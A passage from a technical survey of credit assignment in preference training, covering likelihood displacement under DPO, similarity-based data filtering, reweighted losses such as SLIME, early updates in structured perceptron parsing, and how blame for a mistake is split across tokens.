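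Whether this assumption holds depends on how the pair was produced. If an editor changes only the first "102" in the accepted output, the rejected output reads "17 × 6 = 112, and 102 + 5 = 107". The assumption holds here because the second "102" is surprising after "112". In the original worked pair, the model carries its own mistake forward, and "117" after "112 + 5 =" may be as predictable as "107" after "102 + 5 =". If so, the theorem gives no reason to expect the probabilities of the later tokens to fall.

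To test the theory, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. One dataset used single-word outputs, "Positive" or "Negative". Others added a short suffix ("sentiment") or a longer one ("sentiment based on my judgement"). The accepted output's probability rose only in the single-word case, and it fell further with the long suffix than with the short one. They also compared gradients token by token in outputs with text on both sides of the label. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of identical tokens were closely aligned.

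The results follow the predicted order but don't confirm the condition itself. The paper acknowledges that the accepted output lost probability in the two suffix datasets even though the inner product had not crossed the threshold, and suggests that the first-order approximation is too loose. Interference between examples could also be responsible. The condition describes one pair in isolation, but in this dataset the same sentence is the accepted output for some statements and the rejected output for others.

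### How the prefix moves

The same decomposition shows how the probability of a shared prefix can change although its terms cancel. Its gradient is $a$, and the parameters move by $C(b^+-b^-)$, so

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(\text{prefix}\mid x)\approx C\,\langle a,\;b^+-b^-\rangle$$

The inner product is zero in the theorem only because the simplified model has separate scores for each position. In a transformer, it can have either sign, because the update that makes "102" more likely than "112" also alters weights that produce "17", "×" and "=". Masking the prefix can't prevent the probabilities of these earlier tokens from changing, because the prefix already contributes nothing to the DPO update.

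### Displacement with a single token

Identical suffix tokens don't fully explain why the accepted output's probability can fall while the preference loss improves, so suffix truncation can't be a complete remedy. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and produced it with one-token outputs, which have no suffix.

Their prompts each contained a statement, and the model had to answer with a single token whether it agreed. After one round of supervised fine-tuning on the accepted tokens, they trained the model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over those runs:

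| Model | Accepted over rejected | Probability of accepted token | Notable gains by tokens of a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

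Some of these falls are harmless, and Razin and colleagues call them benign. When a model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", for example, the probability that "Yes" lost went largely to variants such as "yes" or "Yes" with a space in front. The researchers call a shift towards clearly worse outputs catastrophic, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". The effect also appeared with IPO and in models without supervised fine-tuning.

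Suffix truncation leaves a pair of single tokens. If the shared prefix is treated as part of the prompt, "102" against "112" has the same form as "No" against "Never". Truncation stops the suffix from contributing to displacement, but the divergent tokens can still cause it. This is likely to be harmful in arithmetic. A fall in the probability of a whole solution might reflect a change of wording, but after "17 × 6 =" almost any probability that "102" loses must go to a wrong number.

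Training on one prompt is artificial, and a varied dataset might counteract the effect or make it worse. Razin and colleagues identify conditions under which other examples lower an accepted token's probability, even when the preferences in those examples don't contradict it.

### Where the probability goes

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own unembedding vector $W_z$, and its raw score is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$. For a single-token pair, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. This raises the score of every token whose vector points that way, even if the token appeared in none of the responses the judge compared.

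An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can favour "Yes". Let the first number represent negation and the second a plain, direct reply:

| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Never | (2, 0) | −2 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). A step in that direction widens the gap between the two by 2, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains most. If "Yes" starts with a higher probability than "Never", the probability of "No" falls. This problem arises because the two negative words are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the negation they share.

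In real training, the token vectors also change, and these changes favour the accepted token. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stays fixed and only the token vectors learn, a single accepted token trained on its own can't lose probability. This explains an apparent conflict with Yuan and colleagues' theorem that single-token pairs behave well, because their model freezes the hidden embeddings and trains only the last layer. The proof also counts against explaining displacement by the squeezing effect, in which pushing down a rejected token mostly benefits tokens that are already probable. In the model used to derive that effect, the upward push on the accepted token is enough to prevent displacement.

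### A similarity score for longer outputs

For outputs of several tokens, the hidden embeddings at different positions matter too. Razin and colleagues condense their contribution into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the accepted and rejected outputs, then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\|S^+\|^2$$

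The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The exact expression weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2. CHES sets all these coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets tested. A higher score predicts more displacement.

Their theorem assumes, for simplicity, that the outputs differ from the first token. They say that it extends to a shared prefix if the first differing tokens take the place of the first tokens. The CHES formula, however, still sums over every position. Let $A$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings up to and including the one that predicts the divergent token, which are identical in both outputs, and let $B^+$ and $B^-$ be the sums for later positions. Then

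$$\text{CHES}=\langle A+B^+,\;B^--B^+\rangle$$

As in the gradient condition, the prefix's squared length cancels, but the prefix still affects the score through its inner products with the later embeddings. If truncation leaves only the divergent tokens, $B^+$ and $B^-$ are empty and the score is zero for every pair. CHES therefore can't distinguish safe truncated pairs from dangerous ones, and distinguishing "No over Never" from "Yes over No" requires the token vectors.

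The CHES score predicted displacement well for full outputs. Razin and colleagues trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, at five levels of CHES. The accepted outputs' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in low-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

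That result qualifies the warning about near-identical pairs but doesn't refute it. UltraFeedback contains answers from different models, so probably few of its pairs resemble the worked pair. Pal and colleagues did find displacement in controlled experiments where the two outputs differed by only a few edits.

Raw CHES also depends heavily on length. Suppose every hidden embedding were the same unit vector. An accepted output of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000, while swapping the lengths would give −7,500. Real embeddings are less uniform, but more than 99% of their inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, and high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected outputs. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version that divides by length.

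### Training to refuse, and refusing less

In their largest experiment, they tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The chat models already refused often, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals.

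On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one, and probability moved to answers that complied.

When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score lower than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the refusal rate from falling, but it improved refusals less than filtering did.

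Discarding 95% of a dataset is drastic. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more was kept. The filter also conflicts with the aim of locating a mistake, because it removes pairs of similar outputs. These give the clearest evidence about which token went wrong, though they can also produce the most displacement. Filtering by similarity may suit refusals, where the whole answer is either acceptable or not, better than arithmetic, where the useful information is in a small difference.

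### Does DPO act only where outputs differ?

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic account of credit assignment in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*. They define decision pivots as checkpoints that every correct line of reasoning must visit. Their method samples several solutions that reach the right answer, and a second model condenses them into a short one. DPO then uses the short solution as the accepted response and the others as rejected responses. They argue that the update raises token probabilities "precisely at the positions where" the outputs differ, and identify those positions with the pivots.

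In the DPO loss, the terms for the shared prefix cancel, but every token after the divergence point remains, even if the same token occurs in both outputs. The update can still change the probabilities of the prefix tokens, because they depend on the same parameters. DPO also doesn't guarantee that the accepted token becomes more likely at the point of divergence. In the single-token experiments, "No" was the accepted token at the only position that differed, and its probability fell to 0.01.

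It is harder to defend the claim that the differences are the pivots. All the solutions in these pairs are correct, so by definition they should all contain the pivots. Suppose the accepted solution is "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107" and the rejected one is "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107". The outputs differ at the first token, so DPO penalises every token of the rejected solution, including "102" and "107". The solutions differ in the extra working, which is not a pivot because the accepted solution is correct without it.

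Cho and colleagues report accuracy gains on logic, medical and mathematical questions. These gains support training on condensed solutions, but they don't show which token probabilities changed. The coloured summary from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues is better evidence that DPO can concentrate on the tokens that matter, although one example doesn't show that the update always does this.

### Rebalancing the two outputs

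Most remedies for displacement adjust the weight of each whole output. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, show how much these remedies have in common. For any loss that depends only on the two outputs' total log-probabilities, the update has the form

$$d_w\,g^+-d_l\,g^-$$

where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are single numbers that they call incentives. The gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$ come from the model and the data, and the choice of loss affects only the two numbers. In DPO the incentives are always equal.

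Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the gradients, assumed positive, and let $R=\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$. Repeating the earlier derivation with unequal weights shows that the accepted output doesn't fall and the rejected output doesn't rise when

$$\rho R\le\frac{d_w}{d_l}\le\frac{R}{\rho}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. For gradients of length 10 and 12 with a cosine of 0.9, it runs from 1.08 to 1.33. DPO's ratio of 1 lies just below it, so the accepted output loses probability. As the two gradients become more alike, the band narrows towards the single value $R$, which leaves little room for error with near-identical pairs.

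Several methods are designed to keep the ratio in this band. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length, which sets the ratio to $R$, a value inside the band whenever the cosine is positive. The reward calibration method of Chen and colleagues rescales the two gradients during training and can be added to an existing loss. They report that it often improves benchmark results as well as the likelihoods.

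Another option is a loss that weights each output by its own log-ratio. In DIL-BCE, the rejected output's weight is $\sigma$ of its log-ratio, and the accepted output's weight is $\sigma$ of its negative log-ratio. If lowering the suffix brings the rejected output's log-ratio to −5, its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.0067, but the accepted output's weight stays at 0.5 if its own log-ratio is still zero. Unlike DPO in the second worked case, DIL-BCE therefore keeps raising the probability of "102" after the rejected output's weight has become small.

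As with SimPO, unequal weights leave a net gradient on the shared prefix. A ratio of 1.2 raises the prefix's probability, so part of any improvement in the accepted output's probability may come from the opening that both outputs share. Rebalancing also doesn't change how the penalty is divided within the rejected output, where "112" and "117" still have the same coefficient. Changing that requires a loss that works on individual tokens, such as one that uses the mask Yuan and colleagues suggest for selecting significant tokens.

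SLIME, short for Stabilized Likelihood Implicit Margin Enforcement, does add a term for individual tokens. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine three parts: a supervised term for the accepted output, a margin term that stops once the gap is large enough, and a penalty when tokens of the rejected output become too improbable. For a rejected token of probability $p$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_l\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-\log p-\delta}\right)^{2.5}$$

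With their settings, $\lambda_l=0.1$ and $\delta=1.25$, the penalty is small at a probability of 0.8 and grows quickly below about 0.29, so it acts as a soft floor on the probability. When the two outputs have equal average log-probabilities, its upward push balances the margin term's downward push at a probability of about 0.016.

The SLIME experiments used three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to multi-turn questions out of 10, SLIME beat DPO for all three. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, DPO did better for Llama3.2-3B, by 11.1 to 9.7. Removing the supervised term from the Gemma model's training objective cut its MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, and removing the floor instead cut it to 5.74.

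The evidence for the floor is the weaker of the two. Changing its exponent from 2.5 to 2 or 3 lowered the score to 5.76 or 5.66, and removing the floor altogether lowered it about as much. The scores showed no steady trend across the exponents tested. On Arena-Hard, removing the floor changed the score by only 1.0, within the reported uncertainty. Afanasyev and Iov also infer from benchmark scores that other losses make models unlearn good outputs, but they don't report the probabilities that would show this.

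SLIME's floor keeps fluent text in a rejected output from being suppressed too far, but it applies to every rejected token. In the worked pair, it would keep the wrong answer "112" from becoming too improbable after "17 × 6 =", just as it would the comma that follows.

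## Stopping at the first error: the early update in structured prediction

In 2004, before large language models, researchers training parsers had to choose between penalising a whole wrong output and cutting it off at the error. Researchers in that field later proved when a full penalty can go wrong and compared the alternatives directly.

Structured prediction means predicting an output with many parts that depend on one another. For example, a part-of-speech tagger labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and a parser builds a tree of the sentence's grammar. Both can work from left to right, one decision at a time, as a language model does.

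### The structured perceptron

The training method comes from Collins's *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models* (2002). A function $\Phi(x,y)$ counts features of a sentence $x$ with a complete label sequence $y$, such as how often a verb follows a noun. Each feature has a weight, and the score of the sequence is the weighted sum $w\cdot\Phi(x,y)$. For each training sentence, the program searches for the sequence $z$ with the highest score. If $z$ differs from the correct sequence $y$, the weights change:

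$$w\leftarrow w+\Phi(x,y)-\Phi(x,z)$$

Collins's example is "the man saw the dog", where the tagger wrongly labels "saw" as a noun. The features are word–tag pairs and runs of three tags. The update adds 1 to the weight for "saw" as a verb and to the weights for the three runs that include that verb tag. It subtracts 1 from the corresponding weights for the noun tag. Features shared by both sequences cancel, including "dog" as a noun, which comes after the error. In DPO that label would not cancel, because it follows different text in the two sequences.

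Collins proved that the number of mistakes in training is bounded if some set of weights ranks every correct sequence above every wrong one. His proof assumes that the search finds the highest-scoring sequence. A simple tagger can guarantee this, but a parser with richer features usually can't because there are too many possible trees. It instead uses beam search, which keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring partial outputs after each step (greedy search is the case $k=1$). The correct partial output can drop out of the beam even if the complete correct output would have scored highest.

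### The early update

Collins and Roark (2004), in *Incremental Parsing with the Perceptron Algorithm*, stopped the search as soon as the correct partial parse dropped out. They updated the weights on the partial parses built up to that point and moved on to the next sentence.

With greedy search, the early update would compare "17 × 6 = 102" with "17 × 6 = 112" in the worked pair. The shared prefix cancels, so the penalty falls on "112" alone. With a wider beam, the leading candidate may have diverged several steps before the correct prefix drops out of the beam, and the update then covers every step from the divergence to that point.

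Collins and Roark argued informally that a correction at the point of the search error should be less noisy, and that training saves time because the parser abandons many sentences early. They reported that the early update made "an enormous difference" to the parser's quality, but left a formal justification to later work.

### Why the cut is safe

Huang, Fayong and Guo (2012) supplied that justification in *Structured Perceptron with Inexact Search* by re-examining Collins's proof. Suppose a weight vector $u$ of length 1 scores every correct sequence at least $\delta$ above every wrong one. Let $\Delta\Phi=\Phi(x,y)-\Phi(x,z)$ be the change an update makes to the weights, and let $R$ be its maximum length. The weights start at zero.

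Each update raises $u\cdot w$ by at least $\delta$, so after $k$ updates the weight vector has a length of at least $k\delta$. An update also changes its squared length:

$$\|w+\Delta\Phi\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|\Delta\Phi\|^2+2\,w\cdot\Delta\Phi$$

If $w\cdot\Delta\Phi\le 0$ at every update, the squared length of $w$ grows by at most $R^2$ each time, so after $k$ updates it is at most $kR^2$. Combining this with the lower bound of $k^2\delta^2$ gives $k^2\delta^2\le kR^2$, so $k\le R^2/\delta^2$. The model therefore stops making mistakes during training after a finite number of updates.

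The condition $w\cdot\Delta\Phi\le 0$ means that the current weights score the wrong sequence at least as high as the correct one. Huang and colleagues call this a violation. Their first premise is that convergence needs a violation at every update, and that exact search matters only because it guarantees one.

The second premise is that a full update after a search error may not correct a violation. The complete correct sequence may already have the higher score, but the beam dropped it before its later parts could raise that score. The update then changes the weights even though they rank this pair correctly and the error came from the search. Huang and colleagues call such an update invalid.

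The third premise concerns the moment when the correct prefix drops out of the beam. Every remaining candidate then scores at least as high as that prefix, so an update on the prefixes always corrects a violation. The early update therefore converges.

This guarantee needs a stronger assumption than Collins's. The weights $u$ must rank correct prefixes above wrong ones, as well as ranking complete sequences correctly.

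### Four words that never converge

Huang and colleagues show that full updates fail on the sentence "fruit flies fly .", where the full stop counts as a word. The correct tags are N N V . (noun, noun, verb, full stop). The tagger can choose N or V for the second and third words, and the other two tags are fixed. It uses only two features, the number of times N follows N and whether a V comes just before the full stop.

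The weights (1, 2) give the correct sequence a score of 3 and the three wrong ones at most 2, so exact search would learn this example. Greedy search with full updates runs as follows, with ties going to N:

| Pass | Weights before | Output found | Its score | Score of correct tags | Violation? | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | N N N . | 0 | 0 | yes | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | N V N . | 0 | 0 | yes | (0, 2) |
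| 3 | (0, 2) | N N N . | 0 | 2 | no | (−1, 3) |
| 4 | (−1, 3) | N V N . | 0 | 2 | no | (0, 4) |

From the third pass on, the correct sequence has the higher score, but greedy search never finds it. The first weight alternates between 0 and −1 for ever, while the second grows by 1 on every pass. The growing weight can't help, because it affects the score only at the full stop, after the search has chosen the other tags.

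An early update would not fix this example, because the information that identifies the right tag for "fly" comes after the point where the update would cut the sequence. Greedy search needs a positive first weight to label "flies" as a noun and a negative one to avoid labelling "fly" as a noun. No weights satisfy both, so the example fails the stronger assumption about prefixes. Early updates would move the first weight back and forth between 0 and −1 too. A beam of two would solve the problem. With the weights (1, 2), it keeps both N N N and N N V until the full stop, which puts the correct sequence ahead.

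### Parsing and tagging compared

On real text, the early update helped greatly in parsing and only slightly in another task. Huang and colleagues trained a parser on the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed text, and measured its accuracy on sentences not used in training. With a beam of 8, full updates peaked at 78.99% after a single pass through the training data, while early updates reached 92.24% but took 38 passes. With greedy search, full updates reached only 60.04%.

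In part-of-speech tagging, full updates did far less harm:

| Beam size | Full update | Early update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.27 | 96.97 |
| 2 | 97.07 | 97.15 |
| 7 | 97.17 | 97.19 |

The share of invalid updates, those that correct no violation, accounts for the contrast. Huang and colleagues found that as the beam widened, the share of full updates that were invalid fell quickly to zero in tagging but levelled off at about half in parsing. The proof predicts this pattern, although the evidence covers only two tasks, which also differ in other ways.

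With a wide enough beam, the tagger learnt almost as well from whole sequences as from sequences cut at the first error, so these results don't suggest that training on text after an error is always harmful. Whole-sequence updates did harm when they corrected the model even though it had not scored the complete wrong output above the complete right one.

### Getting more from each example

Training with early updates is slow because each update ignores the rest of the example after the first error. *Learning Structured Perceptrons for Coreference Resolution with Latent Antecedents and Non-local Features* (Björkelund and Kuhn, 2014) describes an extreme case in coreference resolution, the task of finding which phrases in a document refer to the same person or thing. Each training example was a whole document, and the search usually went wrong long before the end. After 50 passes over the data,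 training still ignored about 70% of the phrases. Even after 100 passes, the best early-update system was more than half a point behind a simpler baseline that learnt from whole documents.

Huang and colleagues proposed three ways to use more of each example while still correcting a violation every time. Suppose the correct prefix drops out of the beam at position 3, and the best wrong prefix then leads it by these invented amounts:

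| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the wrong prefix | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The early update cuts at position 3. The max-violation update cuts at position 5, where the wrong prefix has its largest lead. The latest update cuts at position 7, the last place where the wrong prefix is still ahead. (The printed formula for this update has the inequality reversed.) A full update would run to position 8 and be invalid. The hybrid update uses the whole sequence when that is valid and the early update otherwise, so here it cuts at position 3.

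For the parser with a beam of 8, the results were:

| Update | Passes to best result | Training hours | Held-out accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.4 | 78.99 | 79.14 |
| Early | 38 | 15.4 | 92.24 | 92.09 |
| Hybrid | 11 | 5.6 | 92.26 | 91.95 |
| Latest | 9 | 4.5 | 92.06 | 91.96 |
| Max-violation | 12 | 5.5 | 92.32 | 92.18 |

Max-violation was only slightly more accurate than the early update, but it took about a third of the time. Stopping at the first error is therefore safe but slow. The update can usefully include part of what follows the error, as long as the model still ranks the wrong prefix above the right one. However, Björkelund and Kuhn found in initial experiments that max-violation improved little on early updates.

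*Learning as Search Optimization* (LaSO; Daumé and Marcu, 2005) updates the weights at the error, puts the correct prefix back into the search and continues through the rest of the example. In the worked pair, LaSO would correct "112" towards "102" and resume from "17 × 6 = 102". It could then find a separate mistake in the second sum. It would not penalise "117" after "112 + 5 =", because the search would never reach that prefix.

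Daumé and Marcu compared the methods on a task that combined tagging with grouping words into short phrases. With a beam of 10, LaSO scored 94.4, early updates 93.1 and full updates 92.5. That version of LaSO also used a margin between right and wrong candidates. The plain perceptron version scored 93.5, so if the early updates also used the plain rule, resuming the search added about 0.4 points.

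Huang and colleagues point out that, with greedy search, LaSO amounts to training a classifier at each position given the correct history. This makes it close to supervised fine-tuning, except that LaSO updates the model only on errors.

LaSO also beat early updates in coreference, but with simple features it did worse than the baseline. Björkelund and Kuhn suspected that updating mid-document made the rest of the document too easy, because the weights had just adapted to its names. They added up the corrections and applied them at the end of each document, which gave their best results. Language model training already delays updates in this way, holding the weights fixed while it computes the loss for a batch.

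Negrinho, Gormley and Gordon (2018) note in *Learning Beam Search Policies via Imitation Learning* that neither stopping nor resetting shows the model several of its own mistakes in a row. They propose a third strategy, in which the search continues from the wrong prefixes and training favours those that can still be completed best. In tagging and parsing, a program can compute the best completion, but after "17 × 6 = 112", someone would first have to decide what the best continuation is.

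### Beam search optimisation

Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, brought LaSO to neural networks that generate text. Their network gives each prefix a raw score $f$ instead of a probability. Training runs a beam search with $K$ candidates and adds a loss at step $t$ whenever the correct prefix fails to beat the lowest-ranked candidate by at least 1:

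$$\Delta\left[1-f(y_t,h_{t-1})+f(\hat y_t^{(K)},\hat h_{t-1}^{(K)})\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the correct token, $\hat y_t^{(K)}$ is the last token of the lowest-ranked candidate, and the two $h$ terms are the network's states before those tokens. The factor $\Delta$ can increase the penalty for worse mistakes. After each such failure, the beam restarts from the correct prefix, so later tokens of the wrong candidate do not contribute to the loss. At the final step, the correct output must score higher than the highest-ranked wrong one.

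The table compares this method with ordinary next-word training, using a beam of 5 at test time. BLEU measures overlap with a reference text.

| Task | Next-word training | Beam search optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the order of shuffled words (BLEU) | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Parsing (% of words attached correctly) | 88.53 | 91.00 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 24.03 | 26.36 |

The method also introduced raw scores and search during training, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the cut. The closest evidence is that Wiseman and Rush also tried early updates, which did not work well. This surprised them because early updates had succeeded in parsing.

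The network learnt nothing useful when this training started from random weights, so it needed ordinary next-word training first. With a beam of 6, the program processed 1,458 tokens a second, compared with 13,038 for ordinary training.

### What does not carry over to DPO

The perceptron proof relies on linear scores. The features of a sequence stay the same throughout training, so an update on a given pair always moves the weights by the same vector. In a neural network, the corresponding vector is a gradient, which changes whenever the parameters do. The limit of $R^2/\delta^2$ updates therefore does not apply to DPO.

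The perceptron also needs a known correct answer, such as the one correct sequence in tagging, so that any departure from it is an error. A preference pair doesn't supply one, so the rejected output may diverge from the preferred output without being wrong. The correct answer is already ambiguous in coreference resolution, where annotators mark which phrases belong together but the system links them in a tree, and many trees fit the same groups. Björkelund and Kuhn recompute the "correct" tree as the weights change, and say that it is unclear which tree should define the maximum violation.

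In perceptron training, the model's own search generates the wrong sequences using the current weights. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, in which the rejected output may already be much less probable than the accepted one. DPO does not check for this, since every pair starts with a margin of zero regardless of which output the model makes more probable.

Adding a violation test to DPO would not be enough, because language models usually sample their outputs. Suppose that after "17 × 6 =" a model gives "102" a probability of 0.5 and "112" a probability of 0.3. A greedy perceptron would make no update, because the correct answer already ranks higher, but sampling would still produce "112" three times in ten.

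Language models also normalise their scores differently. *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016) contrasts models that turn scores into probabilities at each step with models that do so once, over complete sequences. In the second kind, a low score late in a sequence makes the whole sequence less probable, including its early choices. This is how the full stop in the four-word example could count in favour of a verb before it. A model that normalises at each step would give the full stop a probability of 1 after either tag, because there is no alternative, so the feature would have no effect.

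Language models normalise probabilities at each step, so making "117" less likely after "112 + 5 =" does not make "112" less likely, except through shared parameters. This is a reason to concentrate the penalty on the divergent token, and it does not depend on the perceptron proof. The risk that the suffix saturates the DPO loss strengthens the case.

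## Which point deserves the blame: first difference, first error or fall in the chance of success

A designer who wants to penalise a single token or step has to choose which one. In the worked pair the choice is easy, because "112" is the first token that differs, the first wrong statement, and the token after which the model is unlikely to reach 107. In many other pairs, these descriptions fit different tokens.

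### Prefix value and token advantage

Write $V(s)$ for the prefix value of $s$, the model's chance of a good output from there. The advantage of a token $a$ is the change in value that it causes:

$$A(s,a)=V(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $(s,a)$ is the prefix with $a$ added to it.

Suppose that after "17 × 6 =" the model writes "102" half the time and a wrong number such as "112" the other half. It reaches 107 in 98% of continuations from "102" and in 2% of those from a wrong number, when it corrects the error. The value just before the product is then 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.50, so the advantage is +0.48 for "102" and −0.48 for "112".

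The token advantages in a complete output add up to the result (1 for a good output, 0 for a bad one) minus the value at the start. If the value is still 0.50 after the shared prefix, the advantages in the rest of the rejected output must add up to −0.50. The token "112" contributes −0.48, and the seven suffix tokens together contribute −0.02.

These numbers depend on the model. A model that checks every product might recover from "112" nine times in ten, so the same mistake would lower its chance of success only slightly.

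### What DPO's log-ratios converge to

DPO never estimates a prefix value, but its log-ratios have a similar meaning once training has fully succeeded. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that at DPO's optimum each token's scaled log-ratio is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal model and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for the token itself. If the judge scores only finished outputs, that reward is zero until the last token, and the scaled log-ratio is simply a change in $V^*$.

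$V^*$ is not quite the prefix value, however. It is the reward that the optimal model can still expect, less a penalty for drifting from the reference model. If a good output earns a reward of 1 and a bad one 0, working backwards from the end of the output gives

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)$$

where $p$ is the reference model's prefix value. When $\beta$ is large, $V^*$ is close to $p$. When $\beta$ is small, $V^*$ stays high until $p$ is tiny. For the rejected output in the example:

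| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $V^*$ before the product ($p$ = 0.50) | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| $V^*$ after "112" ($p$ = 0.02) | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Scaled log-ratio of "112" | −0.59 | −0.32 |
| Scaled log-ratios of the suffix, in total | −0.03 | −0.61 |

At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, about two thirds of the blame falls on the suffix. The optimal model would correct "112" in 99.8% of continuations, compared with 2% for the reference model, so failing to correct it counts as a larger fault than writing it. Token advantages at DPO's optimum can therefore be exactly right by their own definition and still put most of the blame after the mistake.

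The example uses a modest reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means the judge prefers the good output only 73% of the time. A more reliable judge implies a larger gap, which moves even more of the blame to the suffix.

### One pair fixes only a sum

Real training may end far from this optimum. Many combinations of log-ratios give the same margin, so a single pair determines the total for "112" and its suffix but not how that total is split between them.

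Rafailov and colleagues use a general form of this fact. If we assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each prefix $s$ and add $\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each token $a$, the added terms along an output cancel except for the numbers at the two ends. When all outputs start from the same prompt and the number is zero at every ending, the additions move credit between tokens without changing any comparison between complete outputs.

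A second pair that branches somewhere else can settle the division. Suppose both outputs begin "17 × 6 = 112", but one corrects the product and the other goes on to "117". The mistake is part of the shared prefix and cancels, so this pair carries information only about what follows it. If these were the only two ways to continue, the model's probabilities for them would have to add up to one. A reward gap of 1 between them would then fix the score of the failed continuation at −0.61, the value in the table for a $\beta$ of 0.1.

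Few datasets contain such a second pair for the same prompt, so the model has to generalise from other prompts. The division of blame then depends partly on which tokens' probabilities are easiest to change.

More preference pairs don't always help either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which a group of judges prefers output A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. No set of scores for tokens or whole outputs can fit all three preferences.

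### Three definitions

The three candidates for blame are:

- **First difference:** the smallest position $t$ at which $y_t^+\neq y_t^-$. This is the divergence point, and it depends on which accepted output the rejected one happens to be paired with.
- **First error:** the earliest step that is wrong in itself. Finding it requires a standard of correctness but no second output.
- **Largest fall in value:** the token or step with the lowest advantage. It depends on the model whose continuations decide the value.

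Any error in the shared prefix appears in both outputs, so if the accepted output has no errors, the rejected output's first error must come after the prefix. But a judge who checks only final answers may accept an output that contains errors. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions by open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of the solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a mistake on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-style set (Omni-MATH). On hard problems, the rejected output's first error may therefore be in the shared prefix, whose terms cancel in the DPO loss.

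Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues include miscalculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts, as well as missing justifications that affect a solution's validity. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses Uesato and colleagues' older definition, which also covers any step that makes the correct answer unreachable unless the model revises that step.

*LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. It builds its labels with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of flags its verifier placed before the reference step in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The paper attributes most of its gap on that benchmark to the difference in definitions, but says it hasn't tested this directly. Formal checking can also raise false alarms. In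 one example, a mathematically sound step counted as wrong because its Lean translation named a library result in a form that the installed version didn't accept.

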